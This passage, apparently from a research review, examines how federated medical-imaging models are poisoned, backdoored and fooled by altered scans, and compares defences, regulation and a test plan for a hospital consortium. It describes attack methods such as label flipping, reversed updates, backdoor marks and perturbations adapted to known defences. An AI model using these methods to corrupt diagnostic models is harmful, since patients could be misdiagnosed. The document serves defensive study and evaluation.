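In the last row, noise removed most of the trimmed mean's benefit, and always choosing the more common class would have been about 70% accurate. The paper presents this result as a success because its F1 score is four times that of FedAvg under attack.

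The privacy protection was also much weaker than it appears. The paper's formula gives a privacy budget of about 9.3, but this assumes that each round involves one institution chosen at random from the 20, when all 20 took part in every round. Without that assumption, the formula gives 186, which offers no meaningful protection.

Grama, Musat and colleagues (2020) were more optimistic in *Robust Aggregation for Adaptive Privacy Preserving Federated Learning in Healthcare*. They combined noise with robust rules on diabetes data from ten simulated clients and heart data from five, and found that noise did not greatly affect the final results. However, the results depended on the rule. Multi-Krum performed best on the diabetes data under attack but failed on the heart data, even with no bad clients. With two bad clients, the median and an adaptive rule had an error rate of about 9% on the heart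 data, which is about four mistakes in a test set of only 46 patients.

Allouah and colleagues conclude that hospital consortia currently choose privacy and efficiency over robustness. They cite an experiment in which poisoning 10% of the hospitals lowered a pneumonia classifier's accuracy from 85% to below chance and went undetected. In another of their examples, a phone keyboard used both secure aggregation and differential privacy, but two compromised phones still planted a backdoor that made it suggest the attacker's words 94% of the time.

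### Checking updates that stay hidden

Researchers have proposed four main ways to check or limit updates without showing them to the server's operator:

| Approach | What the server's operator learns | Main cost | Tests on medical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs that updates are within bounds | The total, and whether each update passed | Computing time | CT, 100 clients |
| Robust rules under encryption | The result, and sometimes distances between updates | Extra communication or independent servers | Skin photographs, 15 clients |
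| Trusted hardware | The result | Trust in the processor and its maker | None found |
| Aggregation in groups | The total for each group | Weaker privacy | Skin photographs, 15 clients |

A zero-knowledge proof lets a hospital show that its update is no larger than an agreed limit without revealing the update. The hospital first sends a commitment, which prevents it from swapping the update later. The server can then enforce clipping on updates it can't read.

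*Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) introduces RiseFL, which reduces the computation such proofs need by checking an update's size along random directions instead of checking every parameter. Updates up to 1.2 times the limit very likely pass, while those above 1.4 times almost never do. (*Armadillo* (2025) also uses an approximate proof that can pass some oversized updates, but doesn't rely on it alone.) RiseFL's tests included two sets of abdominal CT images, with 10 of 100 clients malicious. It was about as accurate as a strict check on unencrypted updates and more accurate than no check.

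The paper compares the cost of four systems for 100 clients and a small model with 100,000 parameters:

| System | Computing time per client | Server's computing time | Data sent per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 1,536 s | 19 s | 12,500 MB |
| RoFL | 502 s | 8,563 s | 36.6 MB |
| ACORN | 261 s | 5,091 s | 0.3 MB |
| RiseFL | 9 s | 219 s | 3.5 MB |

These times come from a single processor thread, and better hardware would shorten them. *RoFL* (2021) reports 19 to 20 seconds of server time per client for 262,000 parameters, which is less than a tenth of the time per parameter in the comparison. But medical networks are far larger, and the MRI-to-CT model has about 27 million parameters. At RiseFL's measured speed, the server would need roughly five hours per round even with four hospitals, because most of its work would be preparation that doesn't depend on the number of clients.

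A size limit also can't stop label flipping or a gradual backdoor, since neither needs an unusually large update. *PRoVeFL* (2026) criticises existing combined methods for enforcing simple rules such as clipping instead of supporting a range of robust rules. RiseFL can also check an update's direction against a public reference, but, as with FLTrust, this requires trustworthy data. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that clients could prove they carried out a training step correctly. This proof wouldn't reveal false labels, because a hospital can carry out the step correctly on mislabelled data.

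### Robust rules on encrypted updates

A consortium can apply a robust aggregation rule to updates that nobody can read, instead of checking each update's size. In one version, each hospital splits its update into random-looking pieces and sends them to several servers, which apply the rule together. This protects the updates only if the servers' operators don't collude.

Homomorphic encryption instead lets a single server calculate with encrypted numbers. ShieldFL, a defence summarised in *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*, uses it to compare the directions of updates. However, somebody has to hold the key, and *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) warns that a server with the key can decrypt the hospitals' models.

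The geometric median needs only ordinary secure aggregation, repeated several times per round. The server sends out an estimate, each hospital gives itself less weight the further its update is from that estimate, and the weighted total becomes the next estimate. A hospital with altered software could lie about its weight. The repetition also roughly triples communication in every round.

Trusted hardware avoids doing most of this calculation on encrypted data. The server decrypts the updates only inside a protected part of its processor, which its operator can't read, and computes their ordinary median there. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) mentions robust rules designed for one such technology, Intel SGX. The hospitals must trust the manufacturer and check the program that runs in the protected part.

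### Testing hospitals in groups

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) borrows an idea from pooled blood tests. The server places clients in overlapping groups, uses secure aggregation to obtain one combined model per group, and tests each model on a small set of images. For example, if clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 another, and only the first group's model fails, the server suspects clients 1 and 4.

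FedGT was tested on skin photographs with 15 clients in eight overlapping groups of four. The malicious clients labelled melanomas as moles, and the table shows the share of melanomas that the final model classified as moles. One version estimates how many clients are malicious, while the other balances missed attackers against false alarms.

| Malicious clients | No defence | Geometric median | FedGT, estimated number | FedGT, balanced errors | Known attackers removed |
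|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.9% | 21.7% | 16.1% | 15.9% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 25.4% | 23.3% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 21.7% |
| 3 | 30.5% | 29.3% | 18.7% | 19.1% | 21.3% |
| 5 | 38.7% | 38.5% | 22.7% | 17.7% | 20.0% |

The geometric median hardly helped against five attackers. FedGT did much better, and often beat a server given the attackers' identities. Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that it also removed honest clients with very unusual data. With five attackers, these removals lowered balanced accuracy from 60.3% to 54.9% in the balanced version, while the other version raised it slightly to 61.4%. FedGT could therefore exclude an honest hospital with unusual patients.

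The server also needed 100 validation images, and it tested the groups only once, in the fifth of 40 rounds. Testing once kept the extra communication low, but it can't catch an attack that starts later.

The groups gave each client the same privacy as secure aggregation among four clients. A consortium of four hospitals can't have that level of privacy and also identify an attacker. If the server has the totals A + B, A + C and B + C, it can add the first two, subtract the third and halve the result to get A's update. Singling out one attacker among four hospitals takes at least three groups, and three totals always let the server calculate a combination of just two hospitals' updates. A consortium this small therefore has to decide whether it trusts the server, or protected hardware inside it, with individual updates. If it doesn't, limiting the size of updates may be the only practical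 check on poisoning during training.

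## What protects the finished model against altered images?

Anyone with a copy of the finished model can use its gradient to calculate harmful changes to a scan, even if the consortium kept every false label and false update out of training. Darzi and colleagues warned in their first study that a secure infrastructure during training "does not guarantee safety during deployment". Protection has to come from making the model harder to fool, or from checking the images it receives and its outputs.

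### Training on altered images

In adversarial training, developers attack the model while they train it, and teach it to classify the attacked images correctly. This is a min-max problem:

min over w of the average, over all training images, of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(w; x + δ, y) ]

Here w stands for the model's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the change to its pixels. The inner maximum is the attacker's task of finding the change within the limit ε that causes the largest error L. Nobody can solve this exactly for a neural network, so developers approximate it with a few steps of PGD. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images. The software performs both steps in turn for each batch.

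In the four-pixel toy model, the weights were +2, −1, +1 and −1, and an image of a tumour scored 0.10. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.03 can lower that score by 0.03 × (2 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.15, which hides the tumour. Suppose that adversarial training sets the weights of pixels 2 and 4 to zero and raises the constant the model subtracts, from 1.1 to 1.7. The image still scores 0.10, but the attacker can now lower the score by only 0.09, so the model still answers "tumour". However, the model can no longer use any information in pixels 2 and 4 of other patients' images.

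Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* that real medical models do rely on such useful but fragile information. They altered each training image until a model misread it as a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. To a specialist, these would have looked like ordinary images with nonsensical labels. A new model trained only on them still reached a balanced accuracy of 59% on unaltered images of bowel tissue, where guessing would give 11%. It must have learned from patterns that people can't see and that tiny changes can reverse.

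### What robustness costs

Mouton and colleagues also compared ordinary with adversarial training on five medical datasets. When they attacked the models with AutoAttack, a demanding combination of several methods, ordinarily trained models scored at most 0.04%, while adversarially trained models scored 57% to 74%. Adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 percentage points. The table shows the two datasets for which they give exact figures. The degraded images had faults such as blur, noise, altered contrast or compression.

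| Images | Unaltered, ordinary training | Unaltered, adversarial training | Degraded, ordinary training | Degraded, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal OCT scans | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

The improvement on degraded images could matter more to a consortium than the protection against attackers, because hospitals use different scanners and any scanner sometimes produces poor images. But the faults were artificial, the images measured only 32 × 32 pixels, and ordinary training on degraded images might have closed some of the gap. The attacks also used the same ε as the training, four grey levels or about 0.016. The models were not tested at 0.05, the value Darzi and colleagues used.

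Other studies report losses of similar size. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) found that adversarial training cut the success rate of evasion attacks by 58% and clean accuracy by 12%. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that robust models reach a clean accuracy of 50% to 84% on ImageNet photographs, compared with 93.6% for an ordinary reference model. The loss remains substantial when the two models have the same architecture.

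Adversarial training with a ten-step attack also takes roughly 11 times as long as ordinary training, because each batch requires ten extra gradient calculations. The 2025 medical study reports that training took only 1.8 times as long, perhaps because it used the one-step FGSM for many of its images.

In federated adversarial training, each hospital alters its own scans to fool the current global model, trains on the altered scans and sends its update as usual. Every hospital must do the extra computing, including those with old hardware. *MedFedPure* (Karami, Nemati and colleagues, 2025) reports results for small photographs under the insider attack that Kim and colleagues had studied. Adversarial training raised FedAvg's accuracy under attack from 0% to 30% but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 93% to 80%. A personalised version called pFedDef reached 48% under attack but only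 66% on clean images. Clients that trained adversarially on their own were only 30% accurate on clean images, and the attack reduced this to 28%.

Adversarial training also weakens privacy. *Fed-Safe* (Darzi, Sijtsema and van Ooijen, 2023) cites earlier work in which attacks that reconstruct training data became about ten times as effective against adversarially trained models. Mouton and colleagues mapped which pixels affected the classification of a kidney scan, and found that the robust model's map followed the anatomy while the ordinary model's looked almost like noise. This may explain the stronger attacks, because a gradient that resembles a patient's anatomy probably reveals more of it.

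### Fed-Safe

Researchers have tried to get robustness and privacy together. Usynin, Klause and colleagues (2022), in *Can collaborative learning be private, robust and scalable?*, combined adversarial training with differential privacy and model compression, and reported better robustness without a severe loss of performance. Fed-Safe, from October 2023, takes a different route:

1. The hospitals train with clipping and noise, and the server averages their models as usual.
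2. The finished global model goes through a further stage of training on original and altered images.
3. The server adds separate random noise to each hospital's copy.

The noise should make an attack that works on one hospital's copy less likely to work on another's. The paper assigns step 2 to the server in one passage and to the clients in another. If the server does it, the server needs suitable images, which is also a difficulty with FLTrust.

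Darzi and colleagues tested the method on the tumour and lymph-node images from their first study, again with three simulated hospitals. The table compares it with ordinary adversarial training at the smallest and largest of four attack step sizes. Each cell gives the success rate on the attacker's own copy, followed by the average the paper reports for the federation.

| Task | Step size | Adversarial training | Fed-Safe |
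|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma | 0.005 | 3% / 0% | 3% / 0% |
| Glioma | 0.05 | 3% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Meningioma | 0.005 | 12% / 5% | 10% / 2% |
| Meningioma | 0.05 | 46% / 27% | 41% / 15% |
| Lymph-node tissue | 0.005 | 32% / 8% | 31% / 8% |
| Lymph-node tissue | 0.05 | 54% / 32% | 65% / 34% |

The attack's average success rate was lower against Fed-Safe than against adversarial training in six of the 12 settings and higher in one. On the attacker's own copy of the model, Fed-Safe did better in five settings and worse in three, all on tissue images. At the largest step size, the attack fooled the attacker's own tissue model 65% of the time under Fed-Safe, compared with 54% under adversarial training. The paper's text gives improvements of "up to 8%" on the attacker's copy and 27% in the average rate, but the largest differences in its table are 5 and 12 percentage points.

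The results are consistent with the method making the hospitals' copies of the model different from each other more than it strengthens any one copy. That helps against an attacker who uses a single copy to calculate how to alter an image. But Kim and colleagues found that alterations averaged over several clients' models transferred better, so an attacker who knows about the noise could prepare for it. Darzi and colleagues didn't test their method against such an attacker.

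Fed-Safe's better-supported advantage is that it needs fewer altered images. With 20% of the retraining samples, the attack's success rate against the honest hospitals had already fallen to 12.2% on tissue, 9.7% on meningioma and zero on glioma.

### Is zero a perfect defence?

Darzi and colleagues call the glioma result a "perfect defense", but a model that gives every scan the same answer would also score zero. Accuracy on unaltered images would show whether this had happened, but neither of the paper's tables includes it. They state in the conclusion that accuracy stayed comparable to that of conventionally trained models, but give no figure. In the group's first study, the undefended glioma models were right on only 61.84% of unaltered images, so a fairly small drop in accuracy would make such a model useless.

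The meningioma results are more suspicious. With differential privacy, the attack success rate was 0.31% at a perturbation size of 0.01 and 0.32% at 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07. An attack that can change each pixel seven times as much should fool the model on at least a few more images. A model that almost always gives the same answer would produce a rate this low and steady. A very robust model could also produce it, and we can't tell which explanation is right without the accuracy on unaltered images.

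The same doubt applies to the paper's favourable view of differential privacy. Darzi and colleagues conclude that it can improve robustness, since adding it lowered the attack's average success rate from 6.41% to 0.32% on meningioma and from 12.19% to 9.58% on tissue. In their first study, they had called it an option but "not very reliable" because its effect was only partial. The attack succeeded less often against the other hospitals than against the attacker's own copy.

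The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since the later experiments combined the noise with retraining on altered images. But noise can lower attacks' success rate either by making the hospitals' models differ or by making them insensitive to what is in the scan. Both papers warn that privacy noise may reduce accuracy on clean images. Until someone reports accuracy with and without the noise, on both clean and attacked images, it is safer to plan around the earlier, more cautious view.

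### Correcting images at the time of use

Some defences act when an image arrives, without changing the trained model. Fime and colleagues tested two of them on their CLIP-based models. Both work with the embedding, the list of numbers CLIP produces from an image before classifying it.

Test-time counterattack (TTC) adds a little random noise to an image and checks whether its embedding is unusually stable, which suggests an attack. If so, TTC changes the image slightly to move the embedding away from where the attacker put it. CLIPure shifts the embedding towards values more typical of clean images, without changing the pixels. TTC made classification take about 1.2 times as long, and CLIPure 1.8 times.

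The table shows accuracy under attack for the FedAvg models, with the attack success rate in brackets. "Weak" means an ε of 0.01 and "strong" an ε of 0.05.

| Images | Attack | No defence | TTC | CLIPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ CT | Weak FGSM | 66.3% (24.3%) | 20.2% (21.3%) | 66.1% (21.2%) |
| Organ CT | Strong PGD | 49.1% (42.1%) | 16.2% (34.5%) | 53.2% (35.1%) |
| Bowel tissue | Weak FGSM | 28.5% (58.4%) | 28.2% (54.0%) | 33.0% (53.9%) |
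| Bowel tissue | Strong PGD | 12.4% (76.5%) | 22.7% (70.1%) | 19.2% (69.9%) |
| Kidney cells | Weak FGSM | 5.8% (63.7%) | 32.1% (63.7%) | 5.8% (63.7%) |
| Kidney cells | Strong PGD | 0.0% (72.8%) | 32.1% (72.7%) | 0.0% (72.8%) |

On organ CT, TTC did more harm than the attack, although Fime and colleagues write that it consistently reduces attack success rates and partially recovers accuracy. Under weak FGSM, the success rate fell by three percentage points, while accuracy fell from 66.3% to 20.2%. Because the attack changed only 21.3% of the labels, the defended model could have classified at most 41.5% of unaltered scans correctly, compared with 90.1% without the defence. CLIPure left accuracy under attack almost unchanged at 66.1%.

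That calculation assumes that the success rates describe the defended model, but the kidney-cell results cast doubt on this. With TTC, FedAvg's accuracy on kidney cells was exactly 32.07% under every attack at every strength. The backdoored models that seemed to give every kidney image the same answer had the same accuracy. If TTC also made the model give every image the same answer, the success rate should be zero, but the reported rates are 64% to 73%. The success rates with TTC and CLIPure also differ by less than 0.6 points in all 36 FedAvg settings, although the accuracies differ by up to 53 points. Fime and colleagues may have calculated the success rates from something other than the defended model's answers. Accuracy is the better guide here, and clean accuracy with the defences on would be better still, but the paper doesn't report it.

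### Attackers who know the defence

On bowel tissue, the FedPer model with CLIPure was 24.6% accurate under weak PGD, 40.7% under medium PGD and 48.5% under strong PGD. An attack that helps its target more the stronger it gets is aiming at the wrong target. Fime and colleagues reused the attacks from their undefended tests, which look for the change δ that maximises the error of the bare model f:

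L(f(x + δ), y)

The hospital, however, runs f together with a defence D. An attacker who knows this would maximise the error of the whole system:

L(f(D(x + δ)), y)

A member hospital can be expected to know D, because it runs the same software. Results against attacks that ignore the defence therefore show only its best-case performance. Darzi and colleagues mention recent studies in which existing defences became ineffective once the attacker knew about them. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) notes that detectors and noise-removing filters guarantee no protection when they miss a change.

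A defence tested against an adapted attack still needs to be tested on unaltered images. Pelta, another defence for federated models, achieved near-perfect accuracy under an attack designed for transformers, but the review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) notes that Pelta's results don't include accuracy on unaltered images.

### Detecting altered images

A detector needs no changes to the classifier, and each hospital can run one locally. The server doesn't have to inspect anything, which avoids the conflict between secure aggregation and robust averaging. *Privacy-Preserving and Adversarially Robust Federated Learning System*, a thesis on medical images, combines secure aggregation with a detector at every client.

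MedFedPure adds a repair step. A network that has learned to fill in hidden parts of normal scans reconstructs each new image, and a large reconstruction error marks the image as suspicious. A diffusion model then adds noise to the suspicious image and removes it again, which should also remove the attacker's changes. Karami and colleagues tested this on 3,000 brain MRI scans with ten simulated clients. Under PGD with an ε of 0.015, MedFedPure was 87.3% accurate, compared with 49.5% for pFedDef. Both were about 98% accurate on unaltered images.

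This is the best result for a federated medical defence in these studies, and it comes with clean accuracy, but the detector is probably not the only cause. It flags the 18% of images with the largest reconstruction errors. If that share applied to the attacked test images, repairing them could correct at most 18 answers in 100, but the improvement over pFedDef was 38. Either the cut-off came from a different set of images, or the classifier itself was harder to attack. The paper also gives two figures for accuracy under attack on small photographs, 69.13% in the text and 51.43% in the table. Karami and colleagues leave testing against attacks adapted to the defence for future work.

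Flagging a fixed share of scans also causes trouble in a clinic, where nearly all scans are genuine. If one scan in 10,000 is altered, a detector that flags 18% will send about 1,800 genuine scans for repair out of every 10,000. Even a detector that catches every altered scan and wrongly flags only 1% of the others would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. That is tolerable if an alarm triggers a harmless automatic repair, but not if a radiologist has to investigate each alarm.

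### Signed images and limits on queries

With a digital signature, the model's software doesn't have to guess whether an image was altered. The scanner calculates a short code from all the pixel values and signs it with a secret key. Before classifying the image, the software recalculates the code and checks the signature. Changing one pixel by one grey level makes the check fail, so keeping ε small doesn't help an attacker.

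The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (March 2026) recommended attaching such signatures automatically when staff take an image, and linking them to the technologist. It also recommended invisible watermarks. The study behind these recommendations didn't test either measure. A watermark designed to survive editing is weaker against evasion than a signature, because it would also survive the attacker's changes. Darzi and colleagues noted in their first study that nobody had yet validated medical watermarks against attacks in a federation.

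Signatures have practical limits too. Resizing or compressing a scan breaks its signature, so each program between the scanner and the model has to check the existing signature and add its own. A dishonest hospital that controls one of these programs could sign an altered scan. Signatures also don't help if the deception happens before the image is captured, as with Finlayson and colleagues' pattern on a camera lens.

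Limiting how many images a user can submit is simpler, and it slows down an outsider who has to learn about the model by trial and error. It doesn't stop a member, who can make unlimited attempts on its own copy, or an outsider who prepares the attack on a substitute model, as Kim and colleagues' outsider did. Query limits are therefore useful mainly for a diagnostic service whose model has stayed secret and isn't similar to any public model.

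### Can a doctor catch the attack?

A radiologist can catch a noise attack without seeing the noise. If the software reports a tumour and the scan looks healthy, the disagreement is enough to prompt a second look. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) argue in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* that this may make noise attacks easy for experts to catch. This check works only if the doctor reads the scan independently, and it works poorly on borderline cases.

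Zhou and colleagues trained networks to insert cancerous tissue into healthy mammograms and remove it from others. The altered images changed the diagnosis in 251 of the 363 cases (69.1%) that the diagnostic model had originally classified correctly. Removing cancer changed the diagnosis in 42 of 44 cases, and inserting it did so in 209 of 319. In a sense, the model was right to call an image negative once the cancer had been removed from it. Adversarial training can't help with that, but a digital signature from the scanner could reveal the alteration.

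Five breast radiologists then tried to tell real images from altered ones. They identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images, and the most experienced reader had the lowest score. Zhou and colleagues next showed them 100 pairs of real and altered images and tested them again:

| Reader's experience | Altered images identified, before → after | Real images identified, before → after |
|---|---|---|
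| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

Only two readers became clearly better at spotting altered images, and one of them also became much more likely to doubt real ones. The readers did not have patients' histories or earlier scans, which would have helped in a clinic, but they knew they were looking for fakes.

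Doctors are worse at spotting fake images when they don't expect them. In the study that RSNA reported in 2026, researchers showed 17 radiologists a mixture of real X-rays and ones that ChatGPT had generated from scratch. When the researchers asked whether anything seemed unusual, without mentioning the fakes, only 7 of the 17 radiologists (41%) noticed the artificial images, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026). Once they knew that some images were fake, the radiologists classified 75% of the X-rays correctly on average, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. Years of experience again made no difference.

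Human review is therefore a reasonable safeguard against pixel noise but unreliable against false anatomy. It also takes time that hospitals hope to save by using the software. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (2023) describes some imaging systems as already approved for diagnosis without a clinician's input, and an insurer that lets software approve claims has no radiologist reviewing the images either.

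## What should a security review of a hospital consortium cover?

Doctors won't catch every attack, so a consortium has to look for weaknesses before it releases a model. EU law will require some of this work for medical AI, but only from August 2028. The law doesn't specify a test that models must pass, so a consortium that wants a thorough review has to design most of it itself.

### What the law requires

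The most specific legal text is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*). It covers high-risk AI systems, including most software that helps diagnose patients. Makers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults. They must also protect it against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

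None of this applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these requirements for them by a year, to 2 August 2028. A model already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly. But systems meant for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It isn't clear whether further training with a new member's data would count as a significant design change.

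The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, requires software makers to manage risks to information security but doesn't mention poisoning. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess medical devices, expects a single assessment under both laws. The Commission must publish guidelines on how the two fit together by 1 August 2027.

That division may change again. In December 2025, the Commission proposed making the device rules the primary framework, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The European Parliament's health committee has since backed most of the proposal, RAPS reports in *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. RAPS also cites Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD, who expects the AI Act's requirements for medical AI to move into an annex of the device rules. The changes are not yet law, and Parliament aims to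 vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the European Union.

American law is less specific about AI. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of internet-connected devices to submit a list of software components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate cybersecurity guidance on how to do this. Its guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was still a draft in July 2026, and an FDA agenda lists the final version on its lower-priority "B-list".

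The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), could be useful to a consortium that keeps training its model. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, a maker uses such a plan to describe future changes to a device and how it will assess them. A consortium could use one to set in advance the tests every retrained model must pass. However, FDA guidance isn't legally enforceable. The classification of attacks that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is also voluntary, and it gives reviewers a common vocabulary but no criteria for passing.

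### Who answers for a poisoned update?

The wording of Article 15 fits an ordinary product better than a model that several hospitals train together. A member hospital is not obviously an "unauthorised third party", because the consortium authorised it to send updates. The article also describes model poisoning as manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training", but a hospital that sends a false update interferes with the training itself. Lawyers could argue that a dishonest member exceeds its authority, or that the global model it receives in each round is a pre-trained component. Label flipping fits the wording more clearly because it manipulates the training data.

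The EU AI Act may apply even if nobody can prove an attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) points out that a model's outputs can change unexpectedly for adversarial or non-adversarial reasons. A mislabelled archive would probably fall under the duty in Article 15 to resist errors and faults, whatever the hospital intended. The paper also identifies shortcomings in that article and aims to inform technical standards. Article 15 doesn't specify how accurate a model must remain under attack, or how many hospitals an attacker might control.

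The Act's main duties fall on providers, the organisations that put a system on the market or into service, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. If Hospital A releases the consortium's model under its own name, regulators will turn to A first, even if Hospital D sent the poisoned update. A hospital that substantially modifies the model, perhaps by training it further on its own patients' data, may also become a provider.

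Article 25 of the Act also requires a provider to have a written agreement with the suppliers of components and services for its system. The July 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Whether a hospital's update counts as a component or service is unclear, so the members should settle responsibility by contract. The contract should name the provider and specify who may suspend a member and on what evidence, and who pays for retraining. It should also divide the costs when nobody can identify the attacker, which may well happen under secure aggregation.

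### Members, access and data shares

Suppose the four hospitals from the earlier examples want to detect tumours on brain MRI. Hospital A has 400 training scans, B has 300, C has 200 and D has 100. Each has set aside another 100 scans for testing, half of them with tumours.

The review first covers how hospitals join the consortium. Each hospital gets its own digital certificate and signs its updates, so that outsiders can't send any. Someone outside the hospital's research team confirms its number of scans, because an inflated number could give it extra influence over the shared model. All members install the same patched version of the training software, since older versions can contain flaws that let an attacker take over a machine.

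The consortium then records who could alter each part of the system and how it would detect the change. Several checks use a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from a file. If the file changes, so does its fingerprint.

| Part of the system | Who could alter it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Scans and labels | Archive staff, annotators | A doctor from outside the project relabels a random sample |
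| Training program | Research engineers, the coordinator | Each hospital compares the program's fingerprint with the approved one |
| Update | Administrator of the training machine | The hospital repeats one round on a clean machine |
| Global model | Server administrator | Hospitals compare the fingerprints of the models they receive |
| Model in the clinic | Clinical IT staff, software supplier | The software checks the model's fingerprint whenever it starts |
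| New scan | Anyone with access between scanner and model | The software checks the scanner's signature |

If 5% of a hospital's labels are wrong, a random sample of 60 scans has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are wrong, the sample has to be about 300 scans for the same chance. This check would catch a badly mislabelled archive but could easily miss a few false labels on a rare tumour, so reviewers should check all the rare cases.

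The table may also show that one person or company controls too much. If the same contractor administers the training machines at B and D, one stolen password would give an attacker two of the four clients, more than any averaging rule can withstand. The consortium would have to separate the accounts.

The review should next check the largest data share. Hospital A has 40% of the scans, so no hospital holds a majority. But if B left, A would hold 400 of the remaining 700 scans, or 57%, and would determine the result of a weighted median. Malkani found the same problem in the heart-disease data. When either of the two largest hospitals was absent, the other held 59.9% or 63.4% of the weight. The consortium should redo the calculation for every possible departure, and again whenever a member joins.

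### Choosing an averaging rule

With four hospitals and one attacker, the median, geometric median and centred clipping remain valid, while Krum in its standard form and Bulyan don't. To choose among the valid rules, a consortium needs to know how each one treats its worst-served hospital. Malkani's results for the four heart-disease hospitals, without an attack, show why:

| Rule | Average accuracy, unweighted | Average accuracy, weighted | Worst-served hospital, unweighted | Worst-served hospital, weighted |
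|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 70.9% | 74.3% | 66.6% | 63.0% |
| Median | 72.8% | 73.8% | 69.8% | 58.8% |
| Geometric median | 70.1% | 74.5% | 65.8% | 63.4% |
| Centred clipping | 73.4% | 74.7% | 70.7% | 61.6% |

Giving larger hospitals more weight raised average accuracy under every aggregation rule but lowered accuracy at the worst-served hospital. A consortium that compared only averages would choose weighted centred clipping, and accuracy at one member hospital would be nine points lower than with the unweighted version.

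Unweighted centred clipping is a reasonable first candidate for the brain MRI consortium, but it was tested with a simple model on the heart data, which are tables of patient records rather than images. Under attack, it barely outperformed unweighted FedAvg on those data.

### A test plan for four hospitals

The consortium next attacks its own training in a separate test federation, whose models never reach a clinic. Each hospital simulates the attacks on its own machine, so no scans have to move. Four attacks cover quite different threats:

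| Attack | What the test hospital does | Real event it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Trains with "tumour" and "no tumour" swapped | A coding error or a corrupt annotator |
| Reversed update | Sends the opposite of its honest update | A hijacked training machine |
| Quiet shift | Moves its update slightly, within the honest hospitals' normal spread | An attacker who knows the defence |
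| Backdoor | Adds a known mark to some tumour scans and labels them healthy | An attacker who wants certain scans misread |

Every hospital plays the attacker once for each attack. The plan also includes a run without each hospital, to separate the harm of an attack from the loss of that hospital's data, and a run in which everyone is honest:

4 hospitals × 4 attacks + 4 runs with one hospital absent + 1 clean run = 21 runs

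Results vary with random choices such as the order of the images, so the consortium repeats the plan with five random seeds, the numbers that determine those choices. This requires 105 runs for each averaging rule. If each run takes a day and the runs are done one at a time, testing each rule takes 15 weeks.

The consortium can save time by first doing all 21 runs with one seed. Unless these show a clear failure, it then completes the other seeds before any release. This shortcut is better than picking the attacking hospital at random, which Malkani avoided because random variation between runs would hide the differences between attackers.

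Even five seeds leave some uncertainty. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of five runs has a margin of error of about ±2.5 points. With the 20 seeds Malkani used, the margin would be about ±0.9.

With 100 test scans, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about ±8 points. Repeating the training with more seeds doesn't reduce this margin, because it doesn't add patients to the test set. Comparisons between two models are more precise if the hospital tests both on the same scans, because the difficult scans then lower both scores.

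Some groups are too small to test. For breast cancer survival, Malkani excluded regions with fewer than three deaths in the test data from the comparison of worst-served regions. For skin images, a diagnosis had to appear at least five times in a centre's test set to be included. One region that met the breast cancer cutoff lost 14 to 17 points when certain other regions attacked under median aggregation, but Malkani declined to call this a finding because the region had only four deaths.

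### Release thresholds

The consortium should write down its thresholds and settings before it sees the results, or it may adjust them until the model passes. Malkani fixed the rules for choosing settings in advance, used only a held-out part of the training data to apply them, and published dated amendments when two of them failed. For the brain MRI model, the thresholds might be:

- Without an attack, balanced accuracy is at least 75% at every hospital.
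- No single attacker costs any honest hospital more than 5 points, beyond the effect of losing the attacker's data.
- The backdoor's mark raises the share of tumours that the model misses by no more than 5 points.

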